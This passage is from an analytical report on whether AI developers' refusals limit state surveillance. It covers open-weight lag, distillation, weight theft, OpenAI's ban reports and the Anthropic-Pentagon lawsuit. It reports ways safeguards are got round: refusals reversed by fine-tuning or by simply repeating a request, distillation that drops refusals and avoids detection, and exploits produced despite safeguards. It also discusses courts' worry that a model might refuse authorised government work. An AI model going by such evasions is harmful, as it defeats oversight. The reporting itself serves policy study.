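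Other tests suggest a similar pattern. The testing company Vals had models attack two simulated networks, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian summary of a WIRED report. OpenAI's best restricted model completed about 81% of the objectives, and an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek completed 73%. In the harder scenario, where the attacker had to go through one company to reach another, OpenAI's model met 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek's met 21. The gap may be even wider in office work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work to complete without human help. The leading closed models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, whereas open-weight models struggled even with those.

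These results may not apply to surveillance. AISI states that they do not support inferences about other capabilities, and it treats the long attacks as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them. It also cannot tell whether a model stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it could not sustain a long plan, and only the second weakness would matter much to an investigator.

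An agency can also do without a model that sustains a long plan. It could divide a financial investigation into short tasks, as Lermen and colleagues did with identification, and have a human analyst decide what to do after each one. Waiting for the analyst makes the investigation somewhat slower, but the agency can use a less capable model that would fail if left to investigate alone.

The leading developers' head start also offers less protection against surveillance than against hacking. AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as time to prepare, because defenders can use the better model to find and fix software flaws before attackers get a similar one. People under surveillance have fewer ways to prepare. A better model could show a blogger which details identify her, but it could not erase ten years of posts that a ministry has already copied.

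### Released weights

Downloading an open-weight model is the fastest route, because the user pays nothing for training. After release, a developer can take down its own copy of the weights, but other people can still run and share theirs. AISI calls the resulting risk of misuse of models with dangerous capabilities "persistent and irreversible".

A model's built-in refusals do not change this. Developers train a model to decline certain requests by adjusting its weights, and anyone who has the weights can adjust them again, for instance by training the model on examples in which it complies. AISI says refusal training is often easy to reverse this way. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, AISI's testers got round the refusals without retraining the model, by asking a few more times.

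In August 2026, Z.ai said it would hold back GLM-5.3 for about two weeks before publishing the weights, to complete security assessments and strengthen the model's safeguards. CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* lists those safeguards: screening of risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, training to reject malicious tasks, and a programme that would limit the most sensitive functions to verified users. Critics objected that such safeguards become harder to enforce once others can download and alter a model.

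A later test gives some support to the critics. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six versions of it, before users had received the fixes. Each attack cost roughly $1,000. The model's safeguards did not stop the testers from getting these attacks. An agency could use a similar attack to get into the computer of a journalist whose messages it cannot otherwise read.

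Running an open-weight model can also be much cheaper than paying for a closed one. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI put the cost per task at $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, based on the developers' advertised prices. A user could therefore run DeepSeek's model more than 40 times for the price of one attempt with Anthropic's. The extra attempts make up for some of the cheaper model's weakness when the user can recognise a correct answer, as an investigator can when a name leads to a real address.

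The largest open-weight models still need expensive servers, so most individuals can run them only by renting computing power. But Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the best AI models by a year or less. A stalker with a good gaming computer is therefore perhaps a year behind the leading developers, and a government agency with its own data centre is closer.

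Careful developers release weights too. In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, two days before it launched the more capable GPT-5 as a hosted model. There are good reasons to publish weights. AISI notes that users can run open-weight models without sending data to the developer, adapt them to specific tasks, and rely on them not to change. AI safety researchers sometimes need the weights as well.

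### Distillation

Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the same abilities. A developer sends many questions to a strong hosted model, collects the answers, and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones, all without access to the strong model's weights. The weaker model improves mainly in the areas the questions cover. It can also be less cautious than the strong one, because the developer can leave the strong model's refusals out of the training data.

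American developers have accused Chinese rivals of distilling their models. Outsiders can't easily check these accusations because most of the evidence is in the accuser's own logs. A rival can ask millions of questions through many accounts, each of which may look like an ordinary customer's. Anthropic bans second accounts and unauthorised resale for all its customers, which also makes large-scale distillation harder.

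Chinese open-weight models have caught up faster than ordinary gains in efficiency would suggest. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 150. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released less than six months later, scores 148. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used about an eleventh of the computation that OpenAI did. If efficiency tripled every year, six months of progress would have cut the necessary computation by a factor of about 1.7, and even if it rose 60-fold every year, the factor would have been less than 8.

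Distillation could explain part of the difference, but there are other possibilities. Epoch AI labels its estimate for GPT-5 as speculative. Moonshot may also have used better methods from the start, or trained its model with public benchmarks in mind. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* says that another Chinese company, Z.ai, has succeeded because it is very good at its work and has developed its line of models for longer than almost anyone in the industry. The first GLM model appeared in March 2021.

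If Chinese developers depend on distillation, American companies can slow the spread by watching accounts more closely and hiding more of how their models reach an answer. These measures will have little effect on developers who rely on their own skill, and they will inconvenience customers.

A surveillance contractor can also use distillation on a scale too small for anyone to notice. If it wanted a cheap model to sort posts by political grievance, it could pay for a strong hosted model to label 100,000 posts, using 300 tokens for each post and its label. The labels would cost $270 at $9 per million tokens, the upper price implied by Chen and colleagues' costs. The contractor could then train a small open-weight model on them and use it to sort the remaining posts on its own machines. The strong model's developer would see requests much like those from a retailer sorting customer complaints.

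### Theft

A model's weights are stored in files, and someone who copies them gets the model without the developer's monitoring. Pilz and colleagues, citing research by Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, warn that competitors, states and major terrorist groups may try to break into leading developers to steal weights.

A thief who stole a model's weights to gain an advantage over other governments would have a reason to keep them secret, so the capability might spread to one new user instead of the thousands a public release could reach. The developer might not know which model the thief had, or that anything had been stolen. The thief would also need enough computing power to run the model, which a state is more likely to have than a criminal gang.

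For most surveillance, an agency has little reason to steal weights, because it can already download a model suitable for translating calls and sorting posts at almost no cost. Theft makes more sense for work where the best models still have a clear advantage, such as long investigations, or for models that developers offer only to a few customers. Anthropic, for example, offers its Mythos models only to vetted organisations. These models lack some of the safeguards against hacking that its public models have, so a government that stole one would get a hacking tool that nobody can legally download.

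### How far behind open-weight models are

If theft is rare, how soon less careful users get a capability depends largely on how soon an open-weight model has it. Epoch AI found in October 2025 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of three months since January 2023, or about 7 points on its Capabilities Index. When it repeated the analysis in May 2026 for the year to date, the average lag was four months, or 8 points.

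Epoch AI calculates the lag by taking the best open-weight model available on each day and finding the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculates them many times from resampled benchmark results. It counts an open-weight model as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations, which is a generous test for open-weight models. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model's score to be strictly higher, the lag rose from four months to six.

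The 8-point gap also suggests that the four-month estimate is low. Epoch AI compares it to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The comparison shows how much the estimate depends on the method, but it does not establish an eight-month lag, because progress between those releases was uneven and other companies released strong models in the meantime.

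Epoch AI gives two reasons why its estimate may understate the true gap. First, open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot see, than on public ones. This is plausibly because their developers work harder to improve scores on the public tests, which would make the models look more capable than they are in real work. Second, the leading closed developers do not always release their best models, so the index may miss the most capable systems.

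Results on particular kinds of task mostly show longer lags:

| Test | Lag of open-weight models | Date of result |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general capability | 3 months | October 2025 |
| Epoch AI, general capability | 4 months | May 2026 |
| AISI, hacking | 4 to 7 months | 2026 |
| Epoch AI, reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly | about 7 months | September 2026 |
| Epoch AI, hacking | 6 to 7 months | October 2026 |

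The hacking results conflict on how the lag is changing. AISI found open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. But its comparison uses closed models from before April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI does not claim that open-weight models will match those jumps as quickly.

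By October, GLM-5.3 had nearly matched GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview on cyber security. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, ranks it as the best open-weight model on a cyber-only version of Epoch AI's index. Mantell and Stewart give its score as 160, compared with 162 for GPT-5.5 and 165 for Mythos Preview. The best closed models had reached 171 by then. Mantell and Stewart caution that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

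CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI models, also found a substantial gap. It judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The leaders have since moved further ahead in general capability. Epoch AI scored GPT-5.5 Pro at 159 in its May data, and *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November.

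None of these tests measures how well a model can unmask an anonymous account, build a profile of a stranger or follow a person through several databases, so the lag for surveillance work could be shorter or longer than any figure in the table. To measure that lag, researchers would have to repeat studies like those by Chen, Lermen, Staab and their colleagues with each new open-weight model.

For tasks near a performance ceiling, though, the lag matters less than the date on which open-weight models became good enough. Epoch AI's general capabilities index gives a rough idea of that date. The original GPT-4, from the model family behind Staab and colleagues' best results, scores 126. GPT-4o, the weaker of the two models in Chen and colleagues' profiling study, scores 129. DeepSeek-V3, whose weights anyone could download from December 2024, scores 133. The stronger model in Chen and colleagues'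 study, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scores 147, and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 reached 148 in January 2026. Similar general scores don't mean that an open-weight model would profile people equally well. But if the comparison is even roughly right, the developers of the models in those studies can no longer prevent such profiling by closing an account.

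## What happens when a developer refuses

A developer can still refuse to help with surveillance after other models become able to do the same work. Its model can decline a request, its staff can close an account, and its lawyers can insist on a contract clause restricting such use. The user may then give up, carry on but lose time, or reveal enough about the project for the developer to expose it. The user may also turn to another model or supplier, which is called *substitution*. These outcomes can overlap. For example, a police unit might switch to another model while the developer that refused it publishes the unit's plans.

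The developer's logs rarely show whether a user gave up or switched to another model, because the requests stop in either case, so an investigator would have to look for the project itself. Suppose an interior ministry asks for help with a tool that monitors posts about a protest, and the model declines. If the ministry switched, the tool should later turn up in tenders, leaked files or the evidence against arrested protesters, perhaps with another model's name in its code. If nothing turns up, that would fit with the ministry having given up. To show that the refusal delayed the ministry, the investigator would also need to know how long similar tools take to build without a refusal. To show that it made the tool worse, they would have to compare the tool with the one the ministry would have built using the model it wanted. Researchers could run that comparison in a laboratory, but no security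 service is likely to let them run it on a real project.

### Covert users

OpenAI publishes reports on accounts it has banned. Since February 2025, several of these reports have described people who apparently worked for Chinese security agencies or hoped to sell to them.

In the February 2025 case, which OpenAI called "Peer Review", the users brought ChatGPT faulty code from a tool for monitoring social media. Hussain (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant*, recounts that the tool was meant to find human rights demonstrations and pass the results to the Chinese authorities. The users also asked ChatGPT for promotional material, which described sending the tool's output to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents who monitored protests abroad. The tool apparently ran on another company's model, and OpenAI found it only because its makers used ChatGPT to debug it. They already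 had that other model when OpenAI banned them, so they lost a programming assistant and their secrecy but not the model behind the tool.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes two users who asked for documents about surveillance tools. One wanted promotional material and project plans for a social media "probe", supposedly for a government client, that would scan X, Facebook, Instagram, Reddit, TikTok and YouTube for extremist speech and for political, ethnic and religious content. The other wanted a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model", which would compare transport bookings with police records and warn the authorities when certain people travelled. The proposal did not define who counted as Uyghur-related and high-risk.

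OpenAI banned both users but does not report that ChatGPT refused to write the documents. Neither user asked ChatGPT to do any monitoring, and OpenAI could not confirm that a government body had ever used either system. Almost any language model, or a colleague who writes well, can draft a proposal, so bans like these probably matter mainly for what they expose.

Other users asked ChatGPT for names. One asked who funded an X account that criticised the Chinese government, and another asked who had organised a petition in Mongolia. ChatGPT returned only public information, which answered neither question. OpenAI does not call these answers refusals, and the model may have failed to find anything. A user with a purpose-built agent like Lermen and colleagues' might have found more.

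The same report contains a clearer example of switching developers, though it concerns propaganda. In 2024 OpenAI shut down an influence operation it called "A2Z". In 2025 Anthropic shut down an operation that OpenAI linked to the same actor, who had apparently moved from one careful developer to another. OpenAI could make the connection because Anthropic had published details of its case.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) comes closest to documenting what happens after a refusal. In mid-October 2025, a user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who would soon become Japan's first female prime minister. She had criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia. The user's plan had six elements, including negative comments from fake accounts and complaints to Japanese politicians from invented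 foreign residents. ChatGPT refused. At the end of October, the user returned with a status report on the campaign and asked ChatGPT to polish it. The report described a campaign that followed most of the original plan, and claimed that the operation had launched a set of hashtags. OpenAI's investigators found one of the hashtags in posts on X, Pixiv and Blogspot, starting in late October.

The refusal therefore delayed the campaign by about two weeks at most, and possibly not at all, since OpenAI does not know when the operators planned to start. The operators may not have needed another model, because the user had already supplied the outline of the plan.

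The campaign did badly. None of the YouTube videos OpenAI found from it had more than four views, and its most popular meme on Pixiv had 108. The refusal should not get the credit for this. By the user's own count, the platforms took down almost 200 of the operation's accounts in the first few days. OpenAI also concluded from the operations in the report that engagement depended more on how popular the posting accounts were than on the use of AI.

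The user's other status reports described "cyber special operations" against critics of the Chinese government at home and abroad. One claimed there were 300 operators in a single province. The reports also mentioned using AI to monitor and profile people, translate, and write, mostly with open-weight models on the operators' own machines. According to one monthly report, teams had experimented with the Chinese language models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, and with YOLOv8, which detects objects in images. OpenAI could not confirm this. If it is true, no American company could have stopped the profiling by closing an account.

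*PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (OpenAI, June 2026) describes a partial refusal. Users whose vocabulary resembled that of China's public security system asked ChatGPT for the concept of a system that would collect "harmful" information from "key persons" on social media, download videos for analysis and send risk alerts. ChatGPT wrote about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data, but offered no ideas for collecting it. Storage advice is easy to find, so the answer probably neither helped nor hindered the users much.

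These users hid their location to reach ChatGPT, which OpenAI does not offer in China, even though they could have downloaded a Chinese model for free. They did not treat the available models as interchangeable. OpenAI says it cannot tell why they chose ChatGPT. They may have thought it wrote better English comments, which made up much of their work, or they may just have been used to it.

Outsiders have only OpenAI's account of what these people typed. They cannot check how the company linked an account to a state agency or count the cases it missed. OpenAI also has an interest in the story, because it presents its products as "democratic AI" and one of the networks in the June report had spread false claims about the company. But its investigators did match parts of the February case to public posts. For example, the user described a fake obituary for the dissident Jie Lijian, and Voice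 of America had reported such obituaries in 2023.

Selection bias is a bigger problem with OpenAI's reports than honesty. OpenAI can report only on people careless enough to describe a secret project to an American company, and a unit that does everything on a local model never appears in its logs.

Evidence about such units has to come from elsewhere. In *The Party's AI* (December 2025), the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a research organisation partly funded by Australia's defence department, described the use of AI in Chinese policing, courts and prisons. It also reported work on language models for minority languages, including Uyghur and Tibetan, which could help the authorities monitor what speakers of those languages say. Commercial developers have little reason to perfect a model's Uyghur, so a state that wants a model to read Uyghur well may have to pay for the work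 itself. Once China has such models, a refusal from an American developer makes little difference to its police.

### Requests that ChatGPT answers

Many users never get a refusal. Hussain, at Simon Fraser University in Canada, put 55 surveillance requests to ChatGPT in plain language in the spring of 2026. ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of them, or 60%. Hussain used the public website without logging in, ran each of these requests once in a fresh session, and judged every answer by hand. A refusal that contained only general remarks did not count as help.

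ChatGPT most often helped with requests that looked like engineering. It answered six of seven requests about physical infrastructure, such as camera networks, and all four that combined several kinds of surveillance. It answered only four of 11 on disinformation and censorship, and two of seven on automated systems that would watch people with little human review. Someone planning a camera network may well work for a railway, so a developer that refused all such requests would turn away many legitimate customers.

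The 60% figure does not estimate how often ChatGPT helps real users who want to spy on people, because the requests were not a representative sample. Hussain developed them while testing what kinds of help ChatGPT could give, and included some that could be ordinary technical tasks. OpenAI does not disclose which version of the model answered. Each request also came from a new session without an account, so OpenAI had no history to check for patterns and no account to ban. The test therefore left out the part of OpenAI's enforcement that caught the Chinese users.

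### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Unlike a covert user, a government can state the purpose of its request openly and bargain over the terms. The best-documented bargain of this kind is between Anthropic and the American Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out facts that neither side disputes.

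American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using versions called Claude Gov through other companies' platforms. By January 2026 the terms allowed Claude Gov to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. They had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human making the decision. Anthropic could not technically enforce these limits or directly see how the Pentagon used the model. Claude Gov recorded risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic could not access them.

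In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and make Claude available "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it did not, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that would shut it out of Pentagon work and partnerships. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions.

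Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, including non-military business. Texas Public Radio's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) notes that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon hours later.

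Rivals' published terms depend more on how the government interprets the law. Google's agreement allows any lawful purpose, and OpenAI's principles could permit a legally authorised programme. OpenAI made its deal in February but did not publish those principles until July, so they may not reflect the original contract.

The Pentagon's demand for permission does not show that it was planning mass surveillance of Americans. It might have objected to any limit set by a supplier, even on something it did not want to do.

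### Data that the government can buy

The phrase "all lawful uses" matters most where the law is permissive. American agencies generally need a warrant to make a phone company hand over a customer's location history, but they may not need one to buy commercially available data, such as the location histories that data brokers sell. The Washington Examiner's *Why Anthropic is suing the Pentagon* cites a 2022 report from Avril Haines, then the director of national intelligence, as evidence that agencies already collected such data for intelligence purposes.

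Tom's Hardware reports that Amodei objected that the government could buy information about ordinary Americans from brokers and use AI to combine it into a single profile without a warrant. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic made a similar argument in emails to the Pentagon, saying that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address". If buying and analysing the data are both lawful, a contract for all lawful uses covers both.

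An analyst could always build such a profile by hand, but only for a few people. Chen and colleagues' agent profiled people from web pages for under $3 each. At that price, a million profiles would cost less than $3 million, although profiles built from brokers' records could cost more or less, and the agency would also have to buy the records. Two civil liberties organisations, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology, raised the same concern in a court brief about how much data the Pentagon and other agencies collect and the dangers of applying AI tools to it (ACLU and CDT, 2026).

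Unlike the government, a marketing company cannot arrest anyone or put a name on a watch list. This difference weakens the case when the government argues, as it can, that it would be odd to forbid a counter-terrorism analyst to look at the same records a marketing company may buy.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in California and in Washington because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In the California case, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures, then ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August 2026. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it, and had denied the company a fair process beforehand. She also found that the designation broke the law the Pentagon had invoked. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that her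 ruling permanently blocked the designation.

The Pentagon had first argued that Anthropic might tamper with Claude through a back door after delivery. By the time of the ruling, neither side disputed that Anthropic had no such access. Lin also thought the government had not behaved as if it feared sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which would have treated the company as essential to national security. After punishing Anthropic, the Pentagon kept negotiating with it and wrote that "we are very close here". Lin did not order the Pentagon to accept Anthropic's terms, and said it could choose another vendor.

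The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, was more sympathetic to the government. In April it refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* quotes the judges, who weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage military procurement during a war. On 25 September a panel upheld the designation, two to one.

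According to the Associated Press's *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national security work the Pentagon considered authorised by contract. The judges did not doubt the company's good intentions but said the law did not require a bad motive. Their ruling allows the Pentagon to remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work, but does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government.

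The rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest. Lin found that Anthropic had no back door through which to change a model that the Pentagon already had. The D.C. Circuit was concerned with restrictions that Anthropic trains into a model before delivery, which need no back door. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions. The weakness in its reasoning is that it could also justify designating OpenAI or Google. Every careful developer trains its models to refuse some tasks, and the government had conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

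On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the panel had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The case was still open in November (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

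### Who should set the limits

Anthropic's best argument is that a supplier may decide what it sells and on what terms. The Pentagon did not have to accept those terms, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. Anthropic also knew its product's failings better than its customer did. It warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended, which is a problem even for an official who wants to obey the law. Where the law has not caught up with a technology, a supplier's refusal may also give legislators time to act before a practice becomes routine.

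The government's best argument is about accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress and the courts can restrain the Pentagon, but none of them chose Amodei. Another company's chief executive might forbid a use of AI that most voters support. Terms such as "mass surveillance" are also open to dispute, and an officer in the middle of an operation cannot wait for lawyers to settle what they mean.

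The government also needs its tools to work on demand. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem, and the court found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result. But a delay that is tolerable in an office could be dangerous in a war. Texas Public Radio reports that the government's lawyers called AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would hardware. It therefore has to rely heavily on the company that made them.

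These arguments give the Pentagon a good reason to buy from another company, but a much weaker one to stop a defence contractor from using Claude in its civilian business. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon did with Claude, so its ban on mass surveillance protected Americans only as far as the Pentagon chose to honour it. A law against buying location histories without a warrant would bind the agencies whichever company's model they used.

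### If someone else will supply it

Hegseth's remark about other vendors is a short version of the *substitution argument*. If a rival will do the same work, a developer that refuses loses money and influence but prevents nothing. Refusing may even make matters worse by sending the customer to a supplier that monitors its users less.

The argument depends on two quantities. Let H be the harm that a project would do with the refused model. Let q be the probability that the user finds a substitute, and r the harm done with the substitute as a share of H. On average, the refusal prevents this much harm:

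Harm prevented = H × (1 − q × r)

The substitution argument assumes that q and r are both 1, so that refusing prevents no harm. If instead the user has a 90% chance of finding a substitute (q = 0.9) that does 80% as much harm (r = 0.8), refusing prevents 28% of the expected harm. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. For sorting posts by political grievance, both are probably close to 1, because anyone can download a model that does it well enough. For a long financial investigation, r may be a good deal lower, because open-weight models still trail the leading models at that work.

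The Pentagon's behaviour suggests that it did not think Claude was easy to replace. A customer that can easily switch suppliers has little reason to threaten one with compulsion or to keep negotiating after punishing it. By August the government was also discussing using Anthropic's newer model, Mythos, in sensitive work. Part of the reason may be that a model already in government systems is difficult to remove, which would make Claude slow to replace even if it were no better than its rivals.

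A refusal also accomplishes more when other suppliers refuse too. Suppose two rivals could do the job, and each would independently turn it down half the time. A user refused by the first developer then has a 75% chance of finding a willing supplier. If each rival would turn the job down 90% of the time, the chance falls to 19%. This is the best reason for careful developers to adopt similar limits. But a single open-weight model that is good enough for the job raises the chance to nearly 100%.

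A developer can have reason to refuse even if refusing will not prevent the surveillance. Amodei said that he would not let his company's tool be used to profile Americans. Someone asked to drive a getaway car can likewise refuse without proving that the robbery will fail without them. This reasoning may settle what the developer should do, but it does not help the people under surveillance if another supplier takes the work.

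Exposure can help the targets of a harassment campaign, since a dissident who knows about it can warn others and document it. But a developer learns about a project only while the user keeps talking to its model, so gathering this information can mean continuing to help the user. The user behind the Takaichi campaign came back after the refusal because ChatGPT was still useful for editing. If OpenAI had closed the account in mid-October, it might never have learned that the campaign went ahead. But by leaving the account open, it helped a unit that harassed dissidents improve its status reports.

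## The trade in finished surveillance systems

An interior ministry that wants to use facial recognition to find protesters can buy a finished system from a surveillance company. It does not need help from OpenAI or Anthropic, and no language model's usage policy will apply to the sale.

### How a sale works

The vendor supplies nearly every part of the system. Wairagala Wakabi, who co-edited a 2026 study of surveillance in Africa, says in Global Issues' *AI* (2026) that the "smart city" projects Chinese companies sell to African governments usually include cameras, software platforms, data analytics, training and continuing technical support. The cameras send their footage to a command centre, where software reads number plates and recognises faces. According to ADF Magazine, which the US military's Africa Command publishes, a typical African purchase includes 2,000 to 5,000 smart cameras.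 The software can check their footage against identity registers, driving licences and telephone records.

A police force with no AI engineers can run a finished surveillance system, because the vendor has already trained the recognition software and can send its own staff to make repairs. The force still needs officers to act on the alerts, and the state has to provide the registers.

Many buyers also need credit. Semafor's *Africa’s rising spending on Chinese surveillance tech* (2026) illustrates a typical arrangement with a $250 million loan from China Eximbank, a state bank. The borrower gets favourable terms but has to buy cameras from Hikvision and a command centre that Huawei or ZTE builds and services. CSIS's *China’s Smart Cities in Africa* notes that Huawei has its own financing programme for smart-city projects.

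Buying on credit shifts part of the cost of a surveillance system to later governments. If the $250 million loan ran for 20 years at 2% interest (assumed terms), the government would repay about $15.3 million a year. A government that left office after five years would have paid about $76 million while having the use of the whole system, and its successors would owe the rest.

DFRLab's *What is driving the adoption of Chinese surveillance technology in Africa?* (2023) found that African leaders chose Chinese systems because they were affordable and available, and because the leaders expected them to fill gaps in infrastructure and help deal with local security threats.

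Wakabi says that governments that buy these systems come to rely on foreign vendors for maintenance, system management and upgrades, and that parliaments rarely know how the systems work or who can see the data. A vendor could in principle stop abuse by refusing to service a system that police had used against protesters, which would be the nearest equivalent to closing a ChatGPT account. But a company that depends on police contracts has little reason to refuse.

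### Why the leading AI developers have no say

Vendors train specialised models for face matching and number-plate reading, which don't require a large language model. Buyers can run these models on their own servers. In the April 2025 version of *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues give the example of a "safe city" that Huawei sold to Laos in 2015. All the sales they studied took place by 2021, the year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so this trade grew without the models that careful developers now try to control.

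Large American technology companies take part in the trade, but often in roles that give them little control over it. Feldstein's *The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance* reports that in Saudi Arabia, Huawei had contracts to build safe cities while Google and Microsoft ran cloud servers. Neither American company had to approve Huawei's cameras. Only three of the 23 American companies in Beraja and colleagues' data had published bans on exporting surveillance technology to autocratic governments or similar customers. IBM's ban depended on the type of regime, Microsoft's covered police departments, and Google's covered all governments.

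A vendor that wants to add a language model, for instance to summarise police reports, can use an open-weight one, or it may find a state-backed supplier. Global Voices' *How authoritarian states are building an international market for digital surveillance* reports that in June 2026 a deputy chairman of the Russian bank Sberbank said it was offering Russian models that respect "local values" to countries in the Global South. A Russian IT expert quoted in the article says these models lag behind American and Chinese ones, so a buyer might prefer to download a Chinese model.

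### Counting the deals

Surveillance vendors often announce their sales, and Beraja and colleagues used these announcements to build a database of international deals from 2008 to 2021. They started with 1,300 sources that Feldstein had gathered for a 2019 report. Software extracted the buyer, seller and year from each source, and a research assistant checked the results, which left 313 confirmed deals. The researchers then searched the websites and news coverage of every company in Feldstein's report, and later those of 2,878 surveillance AI companies in a financial database.

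Researchers found 1,636 deals in which sellers from 36 countries supplied buyers in 136. China had the most export deals, with 250, but that was only about 15% of the total. The United States came second with 215, and other countries together accounted for more than 70%. China had 158 smart-city deals and Germany had 124.

Deals vary widely in size. Huawei's safe city in Laos and the German company Bosch's security equipment for the bridge between Hong Kong, Zhuhai and Macau each count as one deal. The researchers knew the contract value for only about 5% of deals. Among those, the median was $22.5 million for Chinese sales and $21.5 million for others, which suggests that Chinese deals were not unusually small or large. But such a small share of deals is weak evidence, especially if companies reveal prices only when it suits them.

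The count also includes sales to private companies, on the grounds that many of them resell to governments. Some of the deals probably replaced older equipment, so the number of deals doesn't equal the number of cases of proliferation.

### China's advantage

China exports a great deal of everything, so its lead in surveillance deals might mean nothing special. To test this, Beraja and colleagues compared surveillance AI with other frontier technologies, such as robotic and genomic products. For each technology and each pair of countries, they recorded whether the first country sold any of it to the second. They then estimated this equation for the world's 100 largest economies:

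trade = β0 + β1 × China + β2 × AI + β3 × (China × AI) + controls + error

"Trade" is 1 if a sale took place and 0 if not. "China" is 1 when the exporter is China, and "AI" is 1 when the technology is surveillance AI. The controls include the size of both economies and the distance between them. β1 measures how China differs from other exporters in ordinary frontier technologies, and β2 measures how surveillance AI differs from those technologies for exporters other than China. β3 measures China's extra advantage in surveillance AI beyond these two differences.

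Suppose a typical exporter sells robots to 60 out of 100 countries and surveillance AI to 20, while China sells robots to 60 and surveillance AI to 50. The gap between robots and surveillance AI is 40 countries for the typical exporter and 10 for China. Those gaps differ by 30 percentage points, so β3 would be 0.30.

The estimate of β3 was 0.474, or 47.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.030. It barely changed when the researchers added controls for trade agreements, colonial history, language, religion and geography. β1 was close to zero, so with the controls in place, China was about as likely as other exporters to sell a country ordinary frontier technology, but it had a large advantage in surveillance AI.

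The estimate measures how widely China exports, not how much, so a country that bought one Chinese camera system counts the same as a country that bought ten. In this sample, China sold to 83 countries and the United States to 57, although the two made similar numbers of deals.

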